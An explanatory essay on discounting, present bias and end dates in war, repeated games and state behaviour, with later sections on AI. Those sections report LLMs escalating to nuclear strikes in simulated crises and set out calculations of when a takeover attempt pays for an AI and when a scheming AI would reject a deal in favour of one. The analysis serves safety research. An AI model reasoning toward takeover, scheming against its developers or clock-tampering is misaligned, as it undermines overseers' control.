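When a present-biased agent has only one chance to make a one-off sacrifice for a constant later gain, it chooses like an exponential discounter with a lower discount factor. With β = 0.6, this effective factor is 0.375 at δ = 0.5, 0.84 at δ = 0.9 and 0.983 at δ = 0.99. The bias therefore makes little difference to such an agent if it is very patient.

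### Wars that an agent plans but never starts

An agent that can also act later may keep putting off a war. Take the armed peace example again, with δ = 0.5. The table shows how much better each plan is than staying at peace forever:

| β | Fight now | Fight next period | Fight in two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 4.5 | 2.25 |

Without present bias, the agent fights at once, but with it the agent prefers to fight next period. Waiting avoids a loss of 15 now, but next period the agent will bear that loss and also miss the gain of 30 that an earlier war would have brought. The agent weights this future total of 45 by 0.3, so it counts for only 13.5 today, less than the 15 avoided by waiting. Next period the agent faces the same choice. If it does not foresee its own bias, it keeps planning to fight next period and never fights.

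In general, such an agent delays when βδ is below C/(C + D). With β = 0.6, it does not want to fight if δ is below 0.33. If δ is between 0.33 and 0.56, it keeps planning to fight later but never does. If δ is above 0.56, it fights at once.

Even extremely patient agents can postpone a war indefinitely if the gain per period is small. Suppose a war brings a loss of 15 when it starts and a gain of 1 in every later period. An agent with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99 values fighting now at 44.4 and fighting next period at 49.9, so it will never start the war, although it considers it well worth fighting. Present bias can also prolong a conflict. If the agent could end a standoff with a concession that meant a single loss of 15 but avoided a loss of 1 in every later period, it would keep planning to make the concession next period.

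An agent that foresees its bias knows that a plan to fight next period is worthless if it will only postpone again. In the first example, fighting now is worth 3, so the agent prefers it to never fighting. It may still wait one period if it expects to fight then, but it will not plan to wait two, because that is worth only 2.25. Foreseeing its bias therefore makes the agent more likely to fight this war. An agent could also bind itself in advance, as people do when they save for Christmas in an account they cannot withdraw from earlier.

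Postponement keeps the peace only if both sides postpone. A rival with the same δ and no bias would attack at once.

### Repeated games between present-biased players

A present-biased agent can make a promise sincerely and then break it. Suppose two players who both have β = 0.6 and δ = 0.6 agree to start cooperating in the next round, under threat of permanent defection. Today, each player values keeping the agreement at 2.7 and cheating next round at 2.3. When the round arrives, each values keeping it at 5.7 and cheating at 5.9. Present-biased parties may therefore be more willing to sign a ceasefire that begins next month than one that begins today, but the delay does not make them more likely to keep it.

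Streich and Levy apply this kind of discounting to the repeated prisoner's dilemma and conclude that cooperation is harder than Axelrod suggested. Chade and colleagues develop a more general theory for players who understand their own bias. They model each player as a separate decision-maker in each period, who chooses what is best now given what the player will actually do later.

They find that other players can remove the conflict between a player's present and future wishes. If the others respond to any deviation by switching to the equilibrium that is worst for the player who deviated, that player has no reason to plan a deviation for later. Someone saving alone for Christmas has nobody to punish them for breaking their plan. The threat of punishment makes a player's plans consistent, but it cannot make a player cooperate when the temptation to cheat is too strong.

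Present bias can also do harm that the effective discount factor does not measure. Chade and colleagues compare players who have the same effective factor but different degrees of bias. The less biased players can sustain every outcome that the more biased players can, and sometimes others as well.

The earlier result that greater patience never removes an equilibrium outcome can fail with present bias. In one game from Chade and colleagues, with δ at 0.7, raising β from about 0.52 to 0.57 raises one player's lowest equilibrium payoff from 0.100 to 0.104. Payoffs for that player between those values are no longer possible in equilibrium, although both players now care more about the future. The change is tiny, and in the prisoner's dilemma a higher β or δ can only add outcomes. The folk theorem still holds as both β and δ approach 1.

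Streich and Levy list several anomalies besides present bias for political scientists to consider. People tend to discount small payoffs more than large ones and gains more than losses, and they prefer sequences that improve over time to ones that get worse. If leaders share these tendencies, the threat of a later loss should influence them more than the promise of an equally large gain. A declining state would also find a settlement harder to accept than Fearon's model implies, because its share would shrink over time.

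### Discounting in language models

Some researchers have measured discounting in language models by having them choose between sums of money. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models $1,000 now or a different amount one to 60 months later. GPT-4o's choices fit a hyperbola closely and an exponential curve poorly. Hyperbolas also fit better in larger models, and the paper infers that these models place considerable weight on the future. But a hyperbola can be steep or shallow. *LLM economicus?* (2024) also fitted hyperbolas and found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people do.

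These results do not show that the models have the kind of present bias that matters for postponed wars. *Utility Engineering* always offered one of the sums immediately, so it did not test whether a model's choice would change as the date approached. Its main analysis also left out models whose answers did not form a consistent discount curve. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models it tested, including several that reason before answering, did not respond to delay and reward as regularly as standard discounting requires. Choices about money also do not show how a model would treat a rival. In *EconEvals* (2025), for example, the models chose on behalf of a user, so their answers may reflect the user's presumed preferences.

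### No discounting at all

An agent that does not discount the future (δ = 1) cannot compare war and peace by their total payoffs if both totals are infinite, so it needs another method unless its objective has an end date.

One option is the long-run average, the average payoff over the first n periods as n grows without limit. A one-off loss of 1,000 lowers the average by 1 after a thousand periods and by 0.001 after a million, so in the limit it has no effect on the average. Under the overtaking criterion, the agent instead prefers one course to another if, from some period onwards, the first course's running total of payoffs stays ahead of the second's by at least some fixed amount.

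Take again the two equal agents who would each pay 0.4 once to fight over a good worth 1 per period. Each expects 0.5 per period after a war. The table shows how an agent would respond to four settlements:

| What the settlement gives the agent | δ = 0.99 | Overtaking criterion | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per period | Settles | Settles | Indifferent |
| 0.5 per period, after paying 0.3 once | Settles | Settles | Indifferent |
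| 0.5 per period, after paying 0.6 once | Fights | Fights | Indifferent |
| 0.499 per period | Settles | Fights | Fights |

Under the overtaking criterion, the cost of war still matters when the later payoff streams are equal. Both agents prefer an equal split to war, and either would pay up to 0.4 once to secure it. The bargaining range therefore still allows one-off payments, but no longer allows any change in the permanent shares. An agent offered 0.499 per period would fight, because the expected gains from war exceed its cost after 400 periods.

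With the long-run average, even an equal split gives neither side a reason to prefer peace. This result is harsher than the one for very high patience, because for any δ below 1, a large enough one-off cost deters an agent from fighting over the missing 0.001. The cost must exceed 0.1 at δ = 0.99 and 10 at δ = 0.9999. With δ = 1, no finite cost is enough under either criterion.

Armed peace fares worst because arms spending that never ends lowers the long-run average in full, while temporary war damage does not lower it. In McBride and Skaperdas's example, armed peace brings each side 20 per period and war brings an average of 50 in later periods. Only permanent damage could deter an agent with δ = 1, who would fight even if the war destroyed the whole prize for a thousand years, as long as the prize recovered afterwards.

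Under the long-run average criterion, the gain from cheating once doesn't change a player's average payoff, so the threat of permanent defection deters cheating at any values of T, R and P. But if the other player forgives, a player can also cheat a thousand times and then cooperate forever without lowering its average. Under the overtaking criterion, every gain and loss counts, and two rounds of punishment are enough to deter cheating with the usual payoffs. The punisher's own losses count too, so it may need a reason to carry out the threat.

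Giving up discounting can also reduce the waste from competition. *On the Effect of Time Preferences on the Price of Anarchy* (Li, Dimakis and Courcoubetis, 2025) models a large population whose members compete for resources that become slower to use as more members arrive, as when couriers crowd into the same delivery zone. If members discount exponentially, their combined rate of reward can be an arbitrarily small fraction of what a central planner could achieve, whatever the discount rate. If they maximise their long-run average reward, they always achieve at least half of what the planner could. However, the model does not allow members to attack or eliminate competitors.

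## Objectives with an end date

An agent that does not discount can still compare war with peace if its objective covers only outcomes up to some date. An agent with an end date has less to gain from an investment with each period that passes, whereas an agent that discounts at a steady rate weighs the future the same way at every moment.

Suppose N later periods still count and a sacrifice of C now brings D in each of them. Without discounting, the sacrifice pays only if N is greater than C/D. The table compares the net gain from a sacrifice with C = 3 and D = 1 for two agents:

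| Later periods before the end date | End date, no discounting | No end date, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 6 |
| 10 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | −2 | 6 |

The agent with the end date values the investment more than the discounter does at first, but refuses it once only three periods remain after the current one. An agent that always looks the same number of periods ahead would not change its mind like this, because its horizon moves forward with it.

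A war for dominance is one such investment. Suppose two rivals in McBride and Skaperdas's model together spend 10 per period on arms, and fighting would destroy 30 once. They fight if at least four later periods count, and otherwise they settle. Preventive war also needs enough later periods, as Tingley's remark about two-period games showed.

Keeping a promise is the same kind of investment only if the other player will cooperate until the end in return, and a known end date makes that doubtful. If cheating brings 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, a player who could count on that cooperation would have reason to keep its word while at least two later rounds remain.

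### Backward induction

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In round ten, neither has to fear retaliation, so both defect. In round nine, both know that they will defect in round ten whatever happens, so cooperating now earns nothing later, and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to round eight and every earlier round. Each player scores 10 points instead of the 30 they would each get if both cooperated throughout. The result is the same however patient the players are, even at δ = 1.

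*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) sets out the proof for a game in which a donor can give up an amount c to help someone else. In the last round, the donor gets −c if it helps and 0 if it refuses, so it refuses. In an earlier round, if everyone will refuse in all later rounds, the donor's choice does not affect its future payoff, so it again compares −c with 0 and refuses.

The players' plans unravel in the same way. Against someone who uses grim trigger, the best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect, which earns 32. If both players adopt this plan, each gets 28, but a player who switches to defecting from round nine gets 30. Each wants to defect one round before the other, as the players in Kehagias's duel want to shoot one round earlier.

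The incentive to eliminate a rival through war does not unravel when the end date is known, because the winner's later gains do not depend on the loser's choices. The two rivals above fight at once if ten later periods count. A known end date can therefore remove the reason to cooperate, even in the first round, while leaving the reason to fight until the date is close.

### When cooperation survives a known end

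Backward induction destroys cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end because the single-round game has only one equilibrium. Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* that a version of the folk theorem holds for many other games if they last long enough.

For example, the dilemma could include a third option of breaking off relations for a round, which gives both players −2 whatever the other player does. If both break off relations, neither can do better by changing its move alone, so this is a second equilibrium, worse for both than mutual defection. The players can now agree to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, and to break off relations for the rest of the game if anyone cheats earlier. A player who cheats in round nine gains 2 points but gets −2 instead of 1 in round ten. The agreement holds if δ is at least 0.67, and each player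 gets 28 points.

The original theorem required every player to have a better and a worse equilibrium in the single-round game. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, found the exact requirement, which is weaker. Players need only be able to build up threats in stages, first against those who have something to lose at the end and then, with their help, against the others.

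Cooperation depends on whether players still face a strong enough threat late in the game, and even an endless game may not provide one. In *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1998), Benoît and Krishna construct an endless prisoner's dilemma in which the discount factor starts close to 1 and gradually falls towards 0.5. Mutual cooperation brings 2, mutual defection 0, and cheating a cooperator either 4 or 5. If cheating brings 5, grim trigger needs a discount factor of at least 0.6. The discount factor eventually drops below that, so cooperation becomes impossible from then on and unravels back to the first round. If cheating brings 4, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough, and the players can cooperate forever.

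Uncertainty about the end can also restore cooperation, as in Dal Bó's games with random endings, but not if both players know a latest possible date. If a game may stop anywhere between rounds 7 and 15, both will defect in round 15 if they reach it, so they will also defect in round 14, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round. But this reasoning holds only if each player knows the last possible round, knows that the other knows it, and so on without limit. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from this common knowledge is enough to make cooperation possible.

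Players may also be unsure what kind of opponent they face. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows how this uncertainty can explain the cooperation observed in experiments. Suppose an opponent either uses grim trigger or always defects. In a game of n rounds, a player who cooperates until the last round, or until the opponent defects, gains 2(n − 1) against the first type, compared with always defecting, and loses 1 against the second. Cooperation is worth trying if the chance of meeting the first type exceeds 1/(2n − 1), which is about 5% for ten rounds and 0.5% for a hundred.

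An opponent who would prefer to defect then has a reason to act like a grim-trigger player, because this keeps the other side cooperating. If one player may instead be committed to tit-for-tat, the players cooperate in all but the last few rounds in every equilibrium for which no other equilibrium is better for both. A long game with a known end can therefore look much like an endless one until shortly before it stops.

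### Language models and the last round

People typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in a round they know is the last, according to Affonso (2026) in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Affonso had 25 language models play ten-round games, including the prisoner's dilemma, against one another and against fixed strategies, with the number of rounds stated in the prompts.

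Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and 56.9% of the time in the last. Gemini 3 Pro started at 86.9%, stayed above 54% through round nine and then fell to zero. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round, which matches full backward induction, though it may simply defect whatever the horizon. Affonso points out that Gemini 3 Pro's play resembles the equilibria in which players are unsure about their opponent. He suggests that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but accepts that Claude may just not apply backward induction to these choices.

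A model's behaviour may also change with the next version. Cooperation rates rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over several releases of OpenAI's small models.

Smaller models may not use the end date at all. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters contributed its usual amount in the announced final round at all but one setting for the randomness of its answers. Tests can also fail to tell models when the game will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version of its analysis, which had treated cooperation over 15 rounds as a departure from backward induction. The models had seen the current round number but not the total number of rounds, so their cooperation rates of 89 to 95% were compatible with equilibrium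 play.

### Deadlines in simulated crises

A deadline can also change behaviour by determining who wins. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention. The more aggressive side generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

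Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, which the models knew about. The other twelve each had a deadline between turns 12 and 20, when the side with more territory would win. The table's win counts leave out games between copies of the same model. On the scale for actions, 100 is all-out conventional war, 450 is limited use of nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
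|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive when games had a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Two of the games with a deadline ended with it reaching all-out nuclear war, but only because a rule that simulated accidents made its chosen action more severe. It faced a different mix of opponents in the two sets of games, but its results also reversed against Claude alone. It lost to Claude three times without a deadline and beat Claude three times with one.

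In one game over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind in the final turn. Restraint had kept its options open earlier, but now it meant certain defeat. GPT-5.2 reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of time, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one, the side that hesitated faced annihilation, and in another, defeat would destroy the model's government. Payne acknowledges this problem but thinks the models' consistency across scenarios suggests the deadline explains the difference. There were only 21 games, and a test that ran the same scenario with and without a deadline would be much more convincing.

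The deadline also differs from an end date in an agent's objective. The models were fighting over an outcome that would last beyond the final turn, so the deadline concentrated the stakes on that turn instead of making later consequences irrelevant. Neither condition led to real compromise, and no model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder in any game. The rules gave them little reason to concede, since one side's territorial gain was always the other's loss.

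### Giving an artificial agent an end date

*Can time preferences make AI safe?* proposes an end date as a safety measure for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. The oracle's utility would fall to zero at a set time and stay there. Deceiving people would lower its utility at first and raise it only later. If the gain came after the end date, the oracle would have no reason to deceive anyone, and it might even reveal a possible deception if doing so raised its utility sooner. The author claims no expertise in the field, and someone pointed out in a reply that others have discussed the idea under the name "myopia".

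The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a related condition for an AI to rationally try to take over the world. The AI must care about consequences far enough ahead that it has time to complete the takeover and use the power it gains. An AI that cares only about getting someone coffee in the next five minutes has no reason to attempt a takeover that would take longer than that.

The earlier calculation needs only one change to include this delay. If a takeover lasts m periods, costs C at the start and then brings D per period, it pays only if

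N > m + C/D

Suppose an AI loses C = 3 units of value by attempting a takeover that lasts 12 months, and gains D = 1 unit for each month after it succeeds. If success is certain, the takeover is worthwhile if the AI's objective reaches more than 15 months ahead. If the attempt has an even chance of failing, and the AI loses a further 10 units when it fails, the objective must reach more than 28 months ahead. An objective that ends within the first 12 months makes this takeover not worthwhile, however large D is. A discount factor above zero can't guarantee this, because a large enough D would still make the takeover worthwhile.

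The protection a short horizon gives depends on how fast the AI could act. If it could take over in two months with no risk of failure, a six-month horizon would be long enough to make takeover worthwhile. If it also expected to gain a great deal per month, C/D would be close to zero and a three-month horizon would be enough. Developers would therefore need to shorten the horizon as their systems became more capable, even though they want those systems to handle longer projects.

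Carlsmith expects this demand for longer projects to shape what AI systems care about. A developer that trains an AI to make money over the next year is likely to give it motives that extend at least a year ahead. He thinks this only weakly supports the stronger claim that AIs will care about the whole future. But training might produce a longer horizon than the developer intended, because an AI that cares about the next decade can also do well on tasks that end within a year.

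An end date creates other problems even if the AI adopts it. Like Olson's autocrat who expects a short rule, the AI has no reason to avoid damage that appears only after that date. The oracle proposal also makes utility depend on a clock, perhaps one driven by radioactive decay so that nobody can alter it. If the AI could slow the clock, it would have more time to earn utility, so tampering might be worthwhile well before the deadline. Carlsmith mentions a more exotic possibility, that a short-sighted AI might help another AI take over if it suspected it was in a simulation that would soon reward it for doing so.

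### Deferred payment in deals with AI systems

A short horizon also makes an AI harder to bargain with. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes paying misaligned AI systems to cooperate. An early schemer is an AI that secretly works against its developers but has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. It could reveal its misalignment, report security flaws or stop sabotaging safety research, all of which might help people control more capable systems later.

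In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation that serves the AI's interests. Redwood Research expects most of the money to stay in escrow until people have better tools to check whether the AI kept its side of the deal. They recognise that this fails if the AI strongly prefers to use resources now.

The value of the promise depends on both the delay and the AI's trust. The table assumes a payment of 100 in ten years that the AI believes it has an even chance of receiving:

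| AI's objective | Value of the promise now | Promised payment worth as much as 100 now |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.99 per year | 45 | 221 |
| δ = 0.9 per year | 17 | 574 |
| δ = 0.5 per year | 0.05 | 204,800 |
| Stops counting after five years | 0 | None |

Investing the money at a return of 5% per year would help somewhat, raising the promise's value to the AI with δ = 0.9 from 17 to 28. But Redwood Research warns that implausibly high offers might make the AI trust the developer less, so a developer cannot just keep raising the payment to make up for impatience.

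An impatient AI may even prefer a takeover attempt to a deal if the attempt's payoff would come sooner. Suppose an attempt has a 1% chance of bringing 1,000 after two years, and the AI loses nothing if it fails. The alternative is a payment of 40 after ten years, again with an even chance that the developer pays. Without discounting, the attempt is worth 10 and the deal 20. At δ = 0.9, the attempt is worth 8.1 and the deal 7.0, so the AI attempts the takeover. It accepts the deal only if δ is above about 0.92. If both payoffs came at the same time, its patience would not affect this choice.

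Paying sooner can solve part of the problem. Redwood Research support paying an AI immediately when it can demonstrate better behaviour straight away, and paying it in part when the developer can partly check its work. An AI paid for reporting a security flaw needs to look ahead only until someone confirms the flaw. Paying in advance would not work for longer tasks, because an AI with a short horizon could have no reason to do the work once it had the money. Some promises, such as not holding back good research ideas, may be impossible to check for years. Redwood Research hope that an AI would keep these promises because the deal gives it a stake in a future that people control, but that stake motivates only an AI whose objective extends that far.

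The AI's objective may cover outcomes after the AI is no longer in use. A developer might replace it within a year, but it could still value what the foundation does a decade later.

Even a patient AI has to believe that people will pay what they promise. Redwood Research see this as the main obstacle and compare it with Fearon's commitment problem. An AI cannot enforce a contract in court, so they suggest a foundation whose trustees would have a legal duty to represent the AI. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* adds that researchers often test AIs in fictional situations, which gives the AIs reason to doubt real offers too. Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton propose that developers attach a credible "honest" tag to genuine offers and compensate AIs they deceive during safety tests.

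It is also unclear who makes the promise on the AI's side. A deal with one conversation may not bind other copies of the same model, and the AI normally forgets the negotiation. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the agreement so that it knows about the deal in other conversations.

Transformer also describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic. They gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters, and in some cases offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to take its objections to Fish, who works on the welfare of AI models. The result suggests that an AI may respond to an offer, but gives little reason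 to think that the payment attracted it. The comparison also did not test whether a longer delay would have made the offer less attractive.

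## Evidence from states and their leaders

Experimenters can tell people or language models how likely a game is to continue, but nobody can set a government's discount factor, and it is hard to infer one from its behavior. A government that rejects a settlement may care little about the future, or it may care so much that it will not accept a slightly smaller share forever.

It is also hard to separate a leader's discount factor, expected time in office and the chance that two states will go on facing each other in historical records. Suppose a war for a permanent gain is worthwhile if a leader's effective discount factor is above 0.9. Two leaders both have a discount factor of 0.95 and an 80% chance of keeping office each year, so data on tenure would show no difference between them. If one cares about the country's future after leaving office, that leader's effective factor is 0.95 and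 the leader goes to war, while a leader who counts only benefits that arrive in office has an effective factor of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 and stays at peace.

A leader's views can also change. Tingley repeats the political scientist Jack Levy's example of Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor. Bismarck once said that no government would be foolish enough to let the enemy choose the time of a war it thought inevitable. Later he compared preventive war to suicide for fear of death. He may have come to weigh the future differently, but he may also have become less willing to take risks or less sure that war was coming.

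### Proxies for the shadow of the future

Bearce, Floros and McKibben (2009), in *The Shadow of the Future and International Bargaining*, tried to measure the shadow of the future between states and relate it to their decisions to bargain. They assume that the shadow is longer when two states belong to more of the same international organisations, when their economies grow faster and when their governments do not face an election soon. Tingley welcomes the attempt but objects that these measures could easily pick up other things. Some of the possibilities are easy to see:

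| Proxy for a long shadow | What it comes closest to measuring | What else it could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Many shared organisations | Chance of future contact | Friendly relations, better information about the other side |
| Fast economic growth | Value of future benefits | More money for arms, a coming shift in power |
| Distant elections | Leader's expected tenure | Freedom to ignore voters for now |
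| Shared border | Chance of future contact | More territory to dispute |

The last proxy comes from Fearon, who expects a long shadow of the future between neighbouring states and between the sides in a civil war. These opponents will almost certainly have to deal with each other again, but they also have more to fight about. So even if they fight often, the frequency of war alone can't show whether the long shadow is the cause.

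Another approach is to measure how long an agreement is expected to last. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) compares a random sample of international agreements on different issues. Negotiations took twice as long for agreements with no end date as for short-term agreements and those with an end date. This supports Fearon's claim that a long shadow of the future makes deals easier to enforce but harder to reach. It is better evidence than his informal comparison of border disputes with currency interventions.

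Negotiators choose whether to include an end date, however, which makes the result harder to interpret. If they leave one out when the stakes are high, the stakes may explain the longer talks. If they add one to finish talks that have already dragged on, the true effect of an end date is larger than the comparison suggests. The sample also includes only agreements, so it leaves out talks that failed. Negotiators who want a quick deal can still use the finding by setting an end date, provided they are willing to accept a less durable agreement.

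### Leaders who may lose office

A leader who expects to lose office soon may have little reason to start a war whose benefits come later, but also has little time in office left to lose. Political scientists call the resulting temptation to fight "gambling for resurrection". Suppose victory in a war would add ten years to a leader's tenure, defeat would end it at once, and the chance of victory is only 20%. A leader with one year left can expect 1 year in office from peace and 0.2 × 11 = 2.2 years from war. A leader with eight years left can expect 8 years from peace and 0.2 × 18 = 3.6 from war. If leaders care only about staying in office, only the leader with one year left will choose war.

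Chiozza and Goemans, in *Peace through Insecurity*, tested this idea with data on 1,505 leaders from 162 countries between 1919 and 1992. They recorded each leader separately for every year in office. The United States therefore has two entries for 1953, one for Harry Truman and one for his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, and the crisis it started with Guatemala that year counts as Eisenhower's decision. Because the risk of losing office may affect whether a leader starts a crisis, and a crisis may affect that risk, they estimated both effects together.

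Chiozza and Goemans found the opposite of what the theory of gambling for resurrection predicts. Leaders with a higher risk of losing office were less likely to start a crisis. A higher risk of a crisis also made leaders more likely to lose office. Chiozza and Goemans suggest that democracies start fewer crises overall because their leaders are less secure.

The result fits models in which war is an upfront sacrifice for later gains, since a secure leader is more likely to be in office to enjoy them. It also fits a simpler explanation by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Randolph Siverson, in which secure leaders start wars because they have enough support to survive a defeat. If time horizons matter, secure leaders should be especially willing to fight for gains that take years to arrive, whereas the timing should make little difference if only political safety matters. The data cannot settle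 this or show which crises began because a state feared decline, because each observation describes one leader in one year and leaves out the balance of forces with any particular rival.

Economic growth may also be a poor proxy for the shadow of the future. Chiozza and Goemans found that a stronger economy made leaders more secure, which made them more likely to start a crisis. But with the risk of losing office held constant, economic growth made a crisis less likely. A study that measures only growth and conflict would combine these opposite effects.

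Term limits give a clearer end date than an uncertain hold on power. Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder (2013), in *War and the Reelection Motive*, studied 48 democracies with term limits and found that leaders in their final term were more likely to start conflicts than leaders who could still seek re-election. This seems to contradict Chiozza and Goemans if both studies measure how far ahead leaders look, but what leaders could lose by fighting may matter more than how many years they have left in office. An insecure leader may keep office by avoiding a risky crisis, while a leader in a final term must leave whatever happens, so voters can no longer punish that leader at the next election.

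### Infinite horizons and indivisible land

Leaders may also fight for goals that they expect to outlast them. The political scientist Monica Duffy Toft's *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War* (2001) examines ethnic wars over land that the parties cannot divide. In 2006 she considered indivisibility together with time horizons. Nationalists may see a homeland as a single thing that belongs to past and future generations, and religious believers may expect rewards that never end. She argues that indivisibility and long time horizons are obstacles to bargaining that may explain a substantial part of the violence since the end of the Cold War. Her main case is Russia's two recent wars in Chechnya.

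Indivisibility and a long horizon can both make compromise harder, so it helps to vary them separately. Suppose two sides dispute a territory worth 1 per period, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war costs each of them 2 once:

| | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of war to each side | −1 | 3 |
| If they can divide the territory | They settle, and any split beats war | They settle if each gets at least 0.3 per period |
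| If they cannot divide it | Either would rather give it up than fight | Whichever side would go without it fights |

War breaks out in this example if the land is indivisible and both sides are patient enough that δ exceeds 0.75, but not if only one of these conditions holds. Even at δ = 0.9, a side payment of the kind Fearon suggests could prevent war if the side that keeps the land gives the other a total of between 3 and 7. But this will not work if a side will accept no substitute for its homeland, or does not trust the other to keep paying.

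In most of the models, an agent that dies receives nothing more, so the risk of death is a reason to settle. A fighter who believes in an afterlife, and expects a better one for dying in the war, has less reason to fear being killed. Toft's religious actors may therefore resist compromise because of what they expect after death, even if their discount factor is the same as everyone else's.

Chechnya's history gives some evidence that its status was not completely indivisible. In 1994 Tatarstan, another republic that had claimed sovereignty, accepted a treaty that shared powers with Moscow. The agreement that ended the first Chechen war in 1996 postponed the question of Chechnya's status until the end of 2001, so both sides were able to accept a temporary compromise, whatever their long-term aims. The second war began in 1999. Indivisibility could explain why the truce failed, but so could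 a commitment problem, since each side had reason to fear how the other would use the time.

To find out how much the horizon contributed, researchers would need to compare people who made the same claim to the land but differed in how far ahead they looked. If infinite horizons were the main obstacle to compromise, religious fighters should have been harder to satisfy than secular nationalists even on divisible matters, such as money or government posts. Both groups should have bargained over those matters, and refused only to give up independence, if the main obstacle was indivisibility.

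### How distance in time changes reasoning

In the models, moving an outcome further into the future changes only its weight. Krebs and Rapport argue that it also changes how people think about the outcome. They draw on construal level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed. According to the theory, people think about distant events abstractly and pay most attention to whether the goal is desirable, but as the event approaches, they think more concretely and pay more attention to whether the goal is feasible.

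This could make a leader change course without any present bias. A leader may favour a peace agreement planned for next year because peace is worth having, then turn against it as the date approaches and attention shifts to who will guard each road. The same leader may be too confident about a distant war because its aims are easier to see than its practical difficulties. Abstract thinking could also make compromise harder if it draws attention to principles and away from details that the two sides could trade. The theory therefore does not predict that leaders who think about the distant future will be more peaceful.

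Dvir (2021), in *Shifting Horizons*, studied an earlier step in the decision, when people narrow down their options. He argues that people seriously consider only a few options, even though leaders in a crisis often say they are considering all of them, and that people's time horizons help determine which options they consider. People who care more about later outcomes are more willing to accept sacrifices now and have to deal with more uncertainty, so he expects them to consider a larger and more varied set of options.

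Dvir tested this in a two-phase experiment with people recruited online. Participants first screened possible responses to an international conflict, then chose one. Their time horizons affected the screening directly and the final choice indirectly, by changing which options remained. A leader may therefore fail to settle because nobody kept a settlement on the list, even though the leader would have chosen it over war. Considering more options does not necessarily make compromise more likely, because a longer list may also include a preventive attack.

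In further work, Dvir found that how far ahead people look depends on both their situation and their dispositions. This is a problem for studies that treat horizons as fixed traits. If a crisis shortens or lengthens a leader's horizon, a measure taken in peacetime may be wrong by the time the leader has to choose. Dvir also examined leaders in international conflicts between 1918 and 2015, but had to rely on indirect measures, whereas experimenters can question their subjects directly.

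### The outbreak of war in 1914

Scholars have cited the First World War as evidence both that a short shadow of the future causes war and that a long one does. Stephen Van Evera, whom Tingley quotes, argued in 1985 that the shadow was short because many Europeans expected that a war or a peaceful shift in power would soon decide who controlled Europe. They overestimated the advantage of attacking, believed other states would side with whoever looked stronger, and exaggerated their rivals' hostility. Governments that expect the contest to end soon have little reason to protect future cooperation.

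Van Evera described worries before the First World War about who would control Europe in the long run. Tingley notes that such worries imply a longer "shadow of the future", meaning that leaders gave more weight to later outcomes. The historian Fritz Fischer also emphasized Germany's long-term aims. On this reading, German leaders accepted the risk of war because they cared about later years, when Russia would be stronger.

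The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because "shadow of the future" means something different in each. A government can believe that the next few years will settle a rivalry and still care about how the outcome will affect it decades later. It then sees a low probability that the rivalry will continue but has a high discount factor.

The two explanations differ about what would have preserved peace. If Van Evera is right about the short shadow of the future, convincing governments that no war could settle the contest would have made them more cautious. If fear of decline was the main cause, the prospect of a long rivalry with a stronger Russia would have made Germany more eager to fight, and only a limit on Russia's growth or a reliable guarantee would have helped.

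Some of the best-known evidence fits both accounts. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, recalled after Germany's defeat that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a war soon. Moltke expected Russia to finish rearming in two or three years. He was plainly worried about decline, but he may also have expected a single war to settle the matter. Simple impatience does not easily explain the remark, because a leader who cared only about the next two or three years would have had no reason to fight over what came later. Plans and letters from before the July crisis would be better evidence than Jagow's later recollection, especially if they show how officials responded to news that Russia was rearming faster or that defences had become stronger.

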